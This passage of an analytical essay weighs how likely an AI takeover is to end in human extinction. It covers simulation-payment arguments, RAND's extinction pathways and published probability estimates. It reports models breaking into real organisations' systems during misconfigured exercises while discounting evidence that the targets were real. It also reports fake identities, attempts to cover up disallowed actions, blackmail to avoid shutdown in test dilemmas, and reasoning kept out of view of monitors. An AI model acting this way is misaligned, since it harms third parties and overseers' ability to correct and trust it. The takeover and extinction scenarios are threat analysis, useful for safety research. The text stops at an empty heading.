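Matolcsi still thinks the simulations are the best way for most people to picture the scheme, but after the discussion he wrote that he would now put more emphasis on seeing it as insurance among many young civilisations, including alien ones. None of them knows yet whether it will succeed at alignment, and the ones that succeed rescue the others. If one civilisation in a hundred succeeds and spends a millionth of its resources on rescues, each failure gets about ten billionths. If one in a thousand succeeds, each gets about one billionth,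 which is barely enough. Soares expects failures to be correlated, so that a pool of civilisations as unprepared as ours would contain few that could help.

The two men went on to discuss terms for a bet. Soares accepted that he had been wrong to think survivors couldn't work out which AIs to simulate, and that aliens who spare others because of such an agreement might not be vanishingly rare. But he still expected people's fate to be weird rather than nice, and probably to depend mostly on what some aliens happened to want.

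### Whether the survivors would pay

Soares also doubts that the survivors would want to make the trade, since they couldn't fill a planet with something good if they gave it over to paperclips. He guesses that one big universe is more than twice as enjoyable as two small ones.

Matolcsi answers that not everyone has to agree. If eight billion people divided the universe equally, 80 of them would own a hundred-millionth of it, and he thinks an AI would lose at most that much by waiting a year. He plans to contribute, but he worries that after a million comfortable years he will no longer feel the fear that makes the deal look so attractive now, so he would like to bind his future self to it.

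A commenter compared this to a child who orders his adult self to spend all his money on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi thought the adult might well agree if the child asked for only a hundred-millionth of the money. Others warned that firm promises to unknown minds could expose people to blackmail, and Matolcsi settled for a looser promise to go ahead unless someone found a serious reason not to.

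Soares suggests that the survivors could instead use their own computers to recreate the people the AI had killed, without having to negotiate with it. They might feel that they had rescued someone, but this wouldn't prevent anyone's death on Earth.

### Whether the AI would take the offer

An AI might refuse to give up a planet it can see in exchange for ten that may not exist. Matolcsi guesses that an AI with this attitude couldn't take over the world. But he admits that plenty of people are shrewd about politics and would never let an argument about simulations influence them.

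The AI might also work out that its world is real. Soares thinks a superintelligence could do this, for example, by solving problems that need enormous amounts of computing or by watching how markets full of real people react to its trades. Matolcsi replies that the simulators would be superintelligent too and could interfere with the AI's senses or even its thoughts, and that in the worst case they could stage the test on a real planet under a fake sky.

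Another commenter pointed out that an AI that had conquered the universe could run its own simulations, rewarding young AIs for ignoring humans. If humans rarely win, it would have far more resources for this than they would. Matolcsi thinks the rewards would require the AI to give up a lot, even if the simulations took few resources to run. Some humans would give up many planets to save one Earth, but an AI that valued every planet equally would never make that trade.

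Soares objects to plans that would punish simulated AIs, because an AI that gave in to threats would invite more of them. Matolcsi doesn't want to threaten anyone, so he would let even uncooperative AIs keep running. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations motivates strong agents to protect weak agents* proposes similar leniency because the simulators might be in a test themselves.

### Scans instead of people

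An AI that spares people only for payment will do whatever earns it the most. Matolcsi would pay ten planets for people left alive and free, but he would pay two if the AI killed everyone physically and ran their scanned minds on a computer, provided the copies were conscious. Suppose these rewards are worth ten billionths and two billionths of the AI's resources, sparing people on Earth takes one billionth, and running copies takes a trillionth, as Greenblatt guesses.

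| Chance that the AI is in a test | What it should do |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.05% | Kill everyone |
| Between about 0.05% and 11% | Scan everyone and run the copies |
| Above about 11% | Leave people alive on Earth |

The offer could therefore influence the AI and still leave nobody with a living body. At most levels of real doubt about the offer, scanning people is the better option for the AI.

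If the buyers were aliens the AI didn't expect to meet for 50 million years, it might never run the copies. A stored scan is more like a detailed set of instructions for making a survivor than like a survivor, and the aliens might never use it.

An AI that planned to scan everyone's brain would at least have to keep people alive until it had built the machines to scan all eight billion.

### What is left without this argument

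Matolcsi thinks the prospect of payment is a strong reason not to assign more than an 80% chance to an AI killing literally everyone. Someone who finds the payment argument too speculative can still reject near-certainty if they think an AI is likely enough to care about people for its own reasons.

Greenblatt estimates about an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, whether from its own preferences or from outside payment. In the Redwood Research notes, he initially allows a 20% chance that such a motive wouldn't be enough, which leaves about a 70% chance that it would exist and protect people. If outside payment provides no motive and the AI's own preferences supply a motive half the time, roughly as Christiano suggests, that chance falls to 40%, which is still far too high for extinction to be 99% certain.

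The reader who doubted that aliens would miss humanity gives only a 1% chance that the AI itself would care about people. He adds 1% for trade with branches where humans survive and 5% to 10% for aliens. For someone with those views, the case for doubt depends almost entirely on payment by outsiders.

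## Whether the scenarios need a foolish AI, and what present systems show

The arguments about payment and resources assume an AI that works out what it would gain by sparing people and then acts on the answer. RomanS assumes the same kind of AI when he accuses the pessimists of inconsistency for imagining one smart enough to defeat humanity but too stupid to see that killing everyone is pointless.

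### A pointless goal is not a mistake

An AI could be called stupid for what it wants or for how it pursues it. Turning a planet into paperclips sounds stupid in the first sense, but under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, a superb planner could have that goal. It could predict how pointless people would find the result and still have no reason to stop, unless it already wanted to do things that people found worthwhile.

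A common version of the objection is that a superintelligence would understand what its makers really meant. It surely would, but that doesn't mean it would want the same thing. People who use birth control may understand perfectly well what natural selection favoured and still not want it.

Intelligence also does more to correct an AI's mistakes than its goals. If an AI miscalculates the strength of a bridge, the bridge may collapse, so the AI has a reason to find the error. It has no such reason to replace its goal, because a new goal would lead it to achieve less of what it now wants. A more intelligent AI should therefore make fewer mistakes in pursuing its goal, but the goal could remain just as strange.

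So killing people would be stupid only if it didn't help the AI get what it wants. But an AI indifferent to people would make no mistake if it killed them for a tiny gain or as a by-product of its factories, and the pessimists' scenario is therefore consistent.

The charge of foolishness works better against an AI that cares about people slightly. If it valued their survival more than what it would give up to save them, letting them die would be a mistake by its own standards. There is some evidence on the separate question of whether powerful AIs make such mistakes.

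### Breakdowns and oversights

John Clark Levin, who thinks Greenblatt expects too few deaths, argued in 2026 that a dangerous AI may not be rational. In his view, when present models defy people, it is usually because they have lapsed into a hallucinating, psychotic or knowingly malicious *persona*, a character that the model plays. He thinks AGI is close enough that its failures will probably resemble these. He imagines an AI whose physics experiment upsets its whole picture of the world, so that it sets out to kill everyone, even at great risk to itself, without weighing human survival against galaxies.

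Greenblatt's partial answer, in the Redwood Research notes, is that developers select AIs strongly for capability, which should remove most kinds of obvious irrationality. An AI that kept falling into delusions would also probably bungle its takeover.

However, the AI would only have to stay sane until it won. Suppose an AI that rules the world has a 0.1% chance each year of a breakdown that kills everyone. Over 300 years, the chance of a breakdown is about 26%. An AI that knew this about itself would have a strong reason to prevent it, since it could easily wreck the AI's other plans. Levin's scenario is therefore most plausible early on, when an AI has great power but hasn't yet had time to make itself reliable.

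Greenblatt worries that an AI might want people to live but never get around to arranging it. He observes that people and organisations almost never do a good job of pursuing tiny aims that need few resources and are unrelated to whatever else they are doing, partly because even these aims take some effort to organise. For example, someone who would pay a penny to avoid crushing a snail still doesn't check the path before every step.

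He considers this "plausible but unlikely" for AIs, which might be better able to handle such things during a huge industrial expansion. A superintelligence could, for instance, assign a copy of itself solely to looking after one minor wish. He also thinks there is perhaps a 30% chance that an AI would care enough about human survival to devote more than a thousandth of its resources to it, and a motive that strong would probably overcome the problem.

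An AI's oversights could endanger people or help them. Suppose it never considers anything worth less than a hundred-thousandth of its resources. It would then overlook its own wish for human survival if that wish were worth a millionth, even if satisfying it took only a billionth. Showing that sparing people takes even fewer resources wouldn't help, because the AI would never make the comparison. But it would also overlook the billionth it could gain by killing people and a one-in-a-trillion chance that they would someday threaten it.

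This AI wouldn't hunt people down for their atoms, but its factories could still kill them without any decision to kill. An AI's oversights therefore protect people mainly from deliberate killing.

### Models that explained the evidence away

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises designed by an outside company. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other cases as severe.

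Its researchers identified two faults. One was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. The other was biased reasoning, in which models discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real. In these four cases, the researchers found no attempt at concealment, no cooperation between models, and no goal beyond the exercise.

The case that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, which put malicious software into a public repository, from which 15 outside machines installed it. To test whether the model could recognise evidence that it was acting on a real system, the researchers showed each piece of evidence separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the incident, only 1% of the model's actions came with written reasoning that clearly described the system as real.

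The researchers then changed the evidence and reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan. When the signs that the target was real were stronger, the model acknowledged this possibility in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, much as before. Only an unambiguous statement that it was dealing with a machine on the public internet reliably stopped it from carrying out the plan by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of reruns.

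A reminder of which systems were off limits also worked for only a short time. The model stopped in 90% of reruns if the reminder came right before its next action, but in only 40% if it had taken three turns since the reminder.

This evidence supports Levin's view that AIs can be irrational, but the irrationality is of a different kind. Mythos 5 kept working and explained away whatever might have required it to stop, rather than turning malicious or losing interest in its task.

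That kind of error may be harder to remove than a delusion. An AI has a reason to correct mistakes that get in its way, but the mistaken belief that nobody real would suffer helped Mythos 5 continue. A superintelligence that sincerely wanted people to live might likewise persuade itself that they weren't conscious, or that a scan of their brains was as good as keeping them alive. It could be extremely good at engineering and still make this mistake.

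The model may also not have been mistaken. Anthropic said in July that Claude seemed to attack real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation, but Anthropic now thinks it relied too heavily on what the model had written. Tests of the model's internal workings gave weak signs that it had doubts it didn't express. From the outside, an AI that wrongly thinks it is harming nobody is hard to distinguish from one that gives the harm too little weight to stop.

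Another Claude model, which Anthropic used only for research, behaved somewhat better. It tested whether the internet it had reached was real, wrongly concluded that this was a replica, and broke into several systems. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name. This may have been luck, since in reruns from that point it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. But when the researchers changed its instructions to let it abandon a broken exercise without penalty, it always quit within four turns of finding that its original target had gone offline.

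Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and ran it 150 times with each of several models. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The automated system running the test tried to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed test.

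In every harmful run, the model treated at least part of the situation as fake. This suggests that an AI that suspects it is in a simulation may conclude that the people in it don't matter, whereas Matolcsi hopes that such doubt would make an AI gentler. The results don't refute him, because the AI he describes would expect a reward for sparing people, and these models had no such expectation.

A separate incident, which Anthropic's finding about concealment doesn't cover, occurred at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government. AISI's *Incident Report* describes "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during one of its cybersecurity evaluations. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. None caused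 real-world harm.

These actions included creating fake online identities, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The testers weren't sure when, or whether, the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world. There is also evidence of AI systems hiding things from their own overseers, which is different from deceiving strangers. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, mentions "attempts to cover up disallowed actions" among recent misbehaviour by Claude and other AI systems.

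### Whether good training carries over

If training can make an AI care about people in situations its developers never anticipated, even a flawed AI might keep some of that concern. The most encouraging evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which studied older Claude models that sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down.

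Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations only reduced its rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%.

Examples in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice worked better still. Misbehaviour fell to about zero, although the model had never practised resisting temptation itself. Training on these examples also improved its results on a separate audit, which the examples modelled on the test had not done. The quality of the reasoning seems to have been crucial. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

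Kutasov and colleagues think the models treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in such stories usually do. The models misbehaved more often when the AI in the story wasn't called Claude. Acting out a story is closer to the kind of failure Levin describes. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the problem, which suggests a remedy.

None of this shows that the methods would work on a superintelligence, and Kutasov and colleagues say that aligning one remains an unsolved problem. They experimented mainly on Anthropic's smaller models and don't know how well the methods scale. Anthropic has used them in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, but the later Opus 4.7 still attacked a company it correctly recognised as real. It assumed the company was a permitted target and almost never questioned this. It went ahead much less often in reruns with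 added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

In December 2026, Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's claim is a general judgement rather than the result of a single experiment, but it fits the earlier findings, in which the examples that closely resembled the test carried over poorly and the advice carried over well. Developers can sometimes get good behaviour to carry over to new situations, but they can't yet do so reliably.

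Developers also have trouble predicting which values a model will learn. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models could receive identical alignment training and still adopt different values, depending on documents they had been trained on beforehand. Developers might use this finding to give an AI better values. The finding also means they can't tell what an AI values just from the examples of good behaviour they trained it on.

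### From a test to the whole world

Soares looks for cases in which different theories of an AI's motives predict different behaviour, and the misconfigured exercises were such a case. In a sealed exercise, a model that cares about strangers would normally behave the same way as a model that cares only about finishing its task. Once the exercise was connected to the real internet, the two should have behaved differently, and Mythos 5 mostly acted like the model that cares only about its task. Soares could reasonably take this as evidence that good behaviour in familiar situations reveals little about what an AI would do with more options.

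Christiano could point to other parts of the same assessment. Mythos 5 mostly stopped when it could no longer deny that the target was real, and the research model gave up its exercise when it had an easy way out. This looks rather like the weak preference his argument requires. But the models may just have learned to stay within the permitted limits of a task, and that rule might not protect anyone after a takeover.

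If the break-ins count as evidence about future AIs, so do the times when models behaved well. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) called most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, though he was still very worried about future ones.

One reason to worry is that a superintelligence would face situations very different from those in its training. *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares the problem to training a program to recognise forks. Most tests show the program a slightly different fork from a familiar angle. A two-pronged wooden fork seen from below through a glass table is much further from anything in its training. Training a chatbot and hoping it will run the world well means relying on it to generalise about as far. The chatbot could still do well, but success on the easier tests is weak evidence that it will.

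Present systems also can't take over the world. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* cites a finding by the 2026 International AI Safety Report that they can't make humanity lose control. So nobody has seen how an AI treats people once it no longer needs them and they can't stop it.

Researchers may also learn less from what future models write. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Much of what Anthropic learned about the break-ins came from reading the models' reasoning.

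Even if most AIs cared about people, most of those that took over might not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of superintelligences care somewhat about people, and that 1% of those and 20% of the rest take over. Only about 31% of the AIs that took over would then care about people.

The break-ins suggest that this effect may be weaker than it looks, because an AI with scruples can apparently find reasons to ignore them. If 10% of the caring AIs took over, about 82% of the AIs in power would care. Some of these might start to act on their scruples after taking over, as Mythos 5 did when the evidence became undeniable, but others might keep finding reasons why the people around them didn't count.

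## Whether an AI could kill every last person

An AI that gave no weight to human lives would still have to reach every person to cause extinction. Killing almost everyone would not be enough, as the table shows for a population of eight billion.

| Share of people killed | Survivors worldwide | Survivors in a city of ten million |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80 million | 100,000 |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | 1,000 |
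| 99.9999% | 8,000 | 10 |
| 99.999999% | 80 | probably none |

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, does the calculation for the second row. He adds that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. If so, an attack that killed 99.9999% of people might still not cause extinction.

The survivors' prospects would depend heavily on where they were. Eight thousand people scattered at random across the world's cities would be in groups of about ten, and many groups might die out without ever finding another. The same number on a single island with farms and fishing boats would do much better. The people hardest to reach often live in communities like that, so the survivors of a real attack might be better placed than the table suggests.

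### Three ways to try

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND study led by Vermeer, examines whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. Vermeer and his two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They then tried to disprove this by looking for such a scenario in three threats that people already worry about: nuclear war, disease and deliberate climate change.

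Vermeer and his colleagues found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. The world's more than 12,000 warheads are too few to target everyone directly or to contaminate all the farmland. Vermeer also thinks the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. Billions of people might die, but some would probably survive the nuclear winter.

The team was less sure about disease. It thought engineered pathogens could probably kill almost everyone they reached, but that communities would isolate themselves once they saw what was happening. An AI would have to go after these communities separately. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was a likely route to extinction, and they didn't rule it out.

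Deliberate climate change was the most serious of the three. Carbon dioxide alone would not be enough, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat, and enough of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat" and a potential refutation of its hypothesis, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). The researchers were unsure what an AI would contribute, since people could in principle do the same without one.

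They also considered an attacker who combined several methods. No single method would then need to kill everyone, and the survivors of a collapse would be less able to withstand the next natural disaster. A population large enough to recover in good conditions might therefore still die out.

In all these scenarios, the team concluded that an AI would need four things:

1. the objective of causing extinction;
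2. control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people, and to hide what it was doing;
4. the ability to keep running with no humans to maintain it.

Current systems are far from meeting these requirements. Axios reports that an AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

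The fourth requirement protects people more than it might seem to. The Sociable reports that in RAND's disease scenario, the infrastructure that keeps the AI running would almost certainly fail once enough people had died. The AI would then be unable to hunt for communities that had isolated themselves. An AI that understood this would wait until it had machines to replace human engineers, but a reckless one might destroy itself by killing billions of people, leaving the other people alive.

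### After the AI has won

RAND's four requirements describe an AI that is still working in secret in a world run by humans. The last of the four stages, from takeover to extinction, starts later, when the AI controls the physical systems and has nobody left to deceive. It may still need people for maintenance, but it can build their replacements openly. Of RAND's requirements, only the objective remains in doubt at that stage.

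The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for awareness of these dangers, made roughly this objection in reply to the study. It argued that conquerors seldom win by killing everybody. When Germany bombed Rotterdam in 1940, about 1,150 people died, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. Those deaths were around 0.01% of the population, and even killing 99.99% would not cause extinction. Once an AI had control, the Observatory said, it could kill the survivors by any means and take billions of years to do it.

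The Observatory also complained that RAND had considered only three methods. A superintelligence might think of others, so three researchers' failure to find an easy method is weak evidence that there isn't one. Some of the Observatory's readers replied that it should describe a better method. Demanding a detailed one would be odd, but no evidence could count against the claim that a superintelligence would think of something. The argument about control is stronger because it doesn't require any unknown technology.

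The Dutch example supports that point but also shows its limits. After the surrender, the Nazis murdered about three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands, while most other Dutch people lived through the occupation. The occupiers had power over both groups, so who died depended mainly on whom they wanted to kill.

Unlimited time doesn't guarantee that an AI would find everyone, because survivors can have children. Suppose 800,000 people survive the first attack and their numbers would grow by 2% a year without further killing. If the AI finds and kills 10% of them each year, nobody is left after about 160 years. If it finds and kills only 1% a year, the population grows. But an AI that ruled the world would presumably get better at searching, while survivors would find it hard to get better at hiding.

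Remote communities could survive an AI that had only one chance to strike, but they could hardly outlast a dominant AI that was determined to kill them. An AI that was killing people only to make itself secure might have little reason to go after them, though. People on a distant island are the least likely to build a rival superintelligence, and they use almost nothing that the AI needs.

RAND's conclusion that extinction could not happen by accident also applies much better before a takeover than after it. Producing enough of the gases while humans were watching would take deliberate effort and a good deal of concealment. After a takeover, the AI would have no one to hide from, and the waste heat from its industry could make the planet uninhabitable even if it had no objective concerning people.

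### Levin's case for all or nothing

John Clark Levin, who doubts that a dangerous AI would be rational, expects a superintelligence to kill either relatively few people or practically everyone. He gives only an 8% chance to a death toll between 1% and 99% of humanity.

Levin's first reason is that people would fight back if an AI's factories began boiling the oceans. Either they would defeat the AI before it had a decisive advantage, or it would exterminate them to end the threat. He thinks an AI would need an oddly balanced preference to kill billions and leave the rest alive. It would have to care enough about people to disempower them without killing them, perhaps at some cost to itself, but not enough to avoid killing billions as a side effect.

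Levin also argues that defences tend to hold until they suddenly fail. Hospitals keep deaths in a pandemic low, but the toll can jump more than tenfold once they are overwhelmed. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy, but massacres may follow as soon as it is beaten. He expects that armies, power grids and supply chains would likewise either stop a superintelligence early or collapse and leave people with almost no protection.

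Finally, Levin thinks an AI's abilities and intentions would have to fall within a small range for it to kill part of humanity, such as half, but not everyone. He compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but he says roughly half of those that do kill someone kill everyone on board, because only a small range of speeds and angles produces an impact that about half the passengers survive. He also notes that within a few decades of Hiroshima, humans could destroy a city centre tens of thousands of times over. A superintelligence might likewise soon be able to kill far more people than exist.

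One commenter on *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (Hutchinson, 2026) shared this intuition. They thought a death rate of around 35% was implausible even in a very violent takeover, and that rates under 5% and over 95% were each more likely.

The airliner comparison depends on all the passengers going through the same crash. Humanity is more like the passengers of thousands of planes. If some planes crashed and others didn't, the overall death toll would usually be somewhere in the middle. An AI's attack would be like a single crash only if it reached everyone at about the same time and with about the same force, which disease and war rarely do. After 1492, disease and conquest killed perhaps 90% of the people of the Americas, but descendants of the survivors still live there.

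The collapse of hospitals and power grids would be catastrophic in a large city, but would make less difference to a village that never had them. Their sudden failure is therefore a good reason to expect a very high death toll, but a weaker reason to expect that everyone would die. RAND's findings on nuclear weapons suggest the same caution, since an arsenal that can destroy every large city many times over still can't kill everyone.

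Levin's upper cluster also combines extinction with cases where an AI keeps a tiny fraction of humans alive in something like a zoo. Those cases barely change an estimate of total deaths, but they don't meet the strict definition of extinction.

### Why a takeover might kill some and stop

Greenblatt expects many more outcomes between no deaths and extinction. In the Redwood Research notes, he writes that the takeover itself could kill most people or almost nobody, depending partly on how powerful the AIs are. Like Christiano, he expects weaker AIs to kill more people, and he says an AI might also kill to keep power before its control was complete.

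Failed attempts could also be deadly. If there are many rogue AIs in different situations, it is more likely that at least one would gain from mass death, even if most would not. That AI might start a pandemic, lose anyway, and leave a weakened world to the next AI that tried. Greenblatt points out that measures that don't prevent a takeover in the long run could still reduce these deaths. Vermeer's recommendations, which include fewer nuclear weapons and better pandemic surveillance, might help, although they would do little against an AI that already ruled the world.

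Other considerations would push an AI towards killing fewer people. It may need human allies for a while, and they would be easier to recruit and keep if it weren't killing everyone else. Mass killing early on would also provoke a stronger response than building up power gradually. Greenblatt cites *AI 2027*, a published scenario in which AIs take over and then kill people. He says the killing hardly improves their chances by that point, and would have added risk if they had done it any earlier.

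In the comments on the Redwood Research notes, he asks what the "marginal returns to death" would be. Killing 90% of people instead of 30% might make an AI more likely to win, if that destroyed the last armies. But the gain from killing 100% instead of 99.99% must usually be close to zero. The remaining people would be few, scattered and poor, so killing them would take the most effort per person and add the least to the AI's security.

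Greenblatt also compares an AI takeover with human coups, which typically kill a small part of the population. Readers objected that coup leaders want a country to rule, whereas an AI doesn't need subjects. He answered that some regimes get their income from minerals and need few citizens, yet their coups are often fairly bloodless too. Another reader replied that those regimes must avoid sanctions to sell the minerals, and an AI that meant to take everything would have no such worry. The objection seems right about an AI that is already secure, but until then an AI would have reason to avoid horrifying people who could attack it.

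One commenter thought that killing everyone to make a takeover easier was by far the most plausible route to extinction, because an AI only slightly smarter than humanity would still have to fear a counter-attack. Greenblatt puts the chance lower. Leaving aside cases where industrial expansion kills everyone, he guesses that a takeover would kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction. Extinction accounts for 5 of those 25 percentage points, so most of the deaths he expects come from takeovers that leave survivors.

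The strange preference that Levin describes may not need to be so finely balanced. The earlier comparison of guarding and killing suggests that a wide range of slight preferences for human survival could lead an AI to kill people while it was weak and protect them once it was dominant. The falling returns to killing suggest that the AI might not have been thorough about killing while it was weak, in which case some people would still be alive to protect.

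### Which takeovers leave survivors

A failed attempt to kill everyone would almost always leave survivors. The AI would fail because someone defeated it or because it broke down before finishing, and in either case it would stop searching for isolated communities. The exception would be an attempt that set off something irreversible, such as a release of gases that kept heating the Earth after the AI was gone.

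A weak AI that relied on human helpers would also leave people alive, possibly a great many of them. Power stations need fuel and spare parts from mines and factories, whose workers need food. A few loyal engineers could not keep all of that running. But this protection would last only until robots could do the work. The helpers would then be in the same position as everyone else under a dominant AI, unless it had a reason to keep its promises to them.

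If an AI made the Earth uninhabitable, it wouldn't have to find anybody. Distance and isolation protect people from disease and war, but not from a whole planet that is too hot. Some people might hold out for a time in sealed shelters with their own power, air and food, but equipment wears out, and the gases that RAND considered can stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. An AI that was still expanding its industry might also want the land under the shelters. People could survive there for long only if the AI maintained the shelters or at least left them alone, and an AI that cared nothing for people would have no reason to do either.

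## The probabilities people give and what follows from them

Greenblatt has made the fullest attempt to combine all these considerations into one conditional probability of extinction. He warns that his notes are low-effort and the subject very speculative, but he gives enough of his inputs for readers to check his arithmetic and substitute their own guesses.

### Greenblatt's 25%

In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt starts with the danger from industrial expansion. He estimates an 85% chance that an AI has at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and an 80% chance that such a motive is enough. Multiplying these gives a 68% chance of survival, which he rounds to 70%. He then lowers the chance that the motive isn't enough from 20% to 15%, because some AIs would have a strong motive and would probably overcome any obstacles. That raises the chance of survival to 72%. Some AIs might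 also not want to expand quickly, which brings it to about 75%.

The remaining 25% is his chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity. He puts the chance that it kills everyone at 15% and doesn't explain the difference. But 15% is also the chance that the AIs have no motive at all to spare people, and he thinks everyone would die in that case. The difference makes sense if a motive too weak to prevent mass death still usually leaves somebody alive.

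He then adds two other causes of extinction.

| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| A wish to kill people, or to do something that amounts to it | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't kill everyone | 5% |

These add up to 24%. The 5% applies only to the 85% of cases in which expansion leaves survivors, so the true sum is about 23%. If the three causes are independent, the total is 1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or 22.5%. Greenblatt's "around 25%" is a fair rounding of such rough guesses.

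His figure for deaths is also consistent with his other estimates. Extinction contributes 25 percentage points. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds 26 points and brings the total to around 50%. The 35% follows from his other numbers too. They imply that when somebody survives, expansion kills about 16% of people on average, the takeover about 21%, and hostile wishes perhaps 3%. If these are independent, they combine to 36%.

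So the arithmetic is sound, and the result depends mainly on the 85%. The next table varies the 85% and keeps his 4% and 5%. It assumes that expansion kills everyone if the AIs have no motive to spare people, and leaves survivors if they do.

| Chance of some motive to spare people | Chance of extinction after a takeover |
|---|---|
| 85% | 22% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 1% | 99% |

Doubling both of the smaller causes would raise the top figure only from 22% to 30%.

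The reader who doubted that aliens would miss humanity found Greenblatt's reasoning sensible but couldn't put the chance that an AI would care "even a little bit" above 10–15%. The separate reasons this reader lists add up to only 7–12%. On either range, the probability of extinction is roughly 86–94%. Someone who disagrees sharply with Greenblatt about the most important number in the calculation would still put extinction well below 99%.

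### Levin's 29%

Levin's figures look close to Greenblatt's but differ in kind, because they are not conditional on a takeover. He gives 29% to extinction or a tiny fraction of humans living on in zoo-like conditions, 8% to a death toll between 1% and 99% of humanity, and 63% to a superintelligence that kills less than 1%. If there is a takeover, he expects around 89% of people to die.

He doesn't show how he gets the 89%, but we can reproduce it by assuming that takeovers happen in exactly the 37% of cases in which more than 1% of people die, and that half of humanity dies on average in the middle group. Expected deaths after a takeover are then (29 + 4) ÷ 37, or 89%. If that is his reasoning, he puts the chance of extinction or a zoo after a takeover at 78% and assumes that every takeover kills more than 1% of people, whereas Greenblatt thinks one could kill almost nobody.

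The 78% is an upper limit on the chance of extinction because it includes cases where people are kept alive in a zoo. If those cases made up a quarter of Levin's top group, his estimate for extinction after a takeover would be 59%.

Levin says his expected death toll is arithmetically closer to Yudkowsky and Soares's but geometrically closer to Greenblatt's. His 89% is 39 points above Greenblatt's 50% and 11 points below certainty. In odds, Greenblatt's figure is 1 to 1, Levin's is about 8 to 1, and 99.9% would be 999 to 1. Evidence would therefore have to multiply the odds by about 8 to move someone from Greenblatt's view to Levin's, and by more than 120 to move them from Levin's to 99.9%.

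### What 99% requires

Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Kraus thinks such confidence is premature. The figure covers the whole chain of stages, so even if Yudkowsky were 99.9% sure of each stage up to and including the takeover, he would have to be 99.8% sure that the AI would then kill Roose. It isn't quite a probability of extinction, since Roose could die while people elsewhere lived.

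To be 99% sure that everyone would die after a takeover, a person can give all the ways of surviving put together no more than a 1% chance. Consider five of them:

- the AI cares slightly about people;
- somebody outside its reach pays it to spare them;
- people stay useful to it;
- it has no wish to expand quickly, and leaves the Earth livable;
- it breaks down before it reaches the last communities.

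Suppose each of the five has only a 5% chance of saving anyone. If they are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. For that figure to reach 99%, each would need to have only about a 1 in 500 chance of saving anyone.

Someone defending near-certainty can reply that these possibilities aren't independent, because most of them require the AI to want something that is easier to get with living people around. If training produces goals as strange as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, the AI won't care about people or find them useful, and it may not want anything aliens would offer in exchange for them. Five possibilities that depend on the same doubtful premise together make survival only a little more likely than one of them would alone.

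This is a good reply to the 77% figure, but it can't by itself raise the chance of extinction to 99%. However closely the five are related, the chance that at least one works can't be lower than the chance that the most likely one works. If each has a 5% chance and they all succeed or fail together, the chance of extinction is 95%. For it to be 99%, even the most likely one can have no more than a 1% chance, so the shared premise has to be almost certainly false.

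The possibility of a breakdown doesn't depend on that premise. An AI that broke down halfway through an extermination would leave survivors whatever its goals were, so a person who is 99% confident that everyone would die needs a separate reason to think such a breakdown very unlikely.

### What the surveys asked

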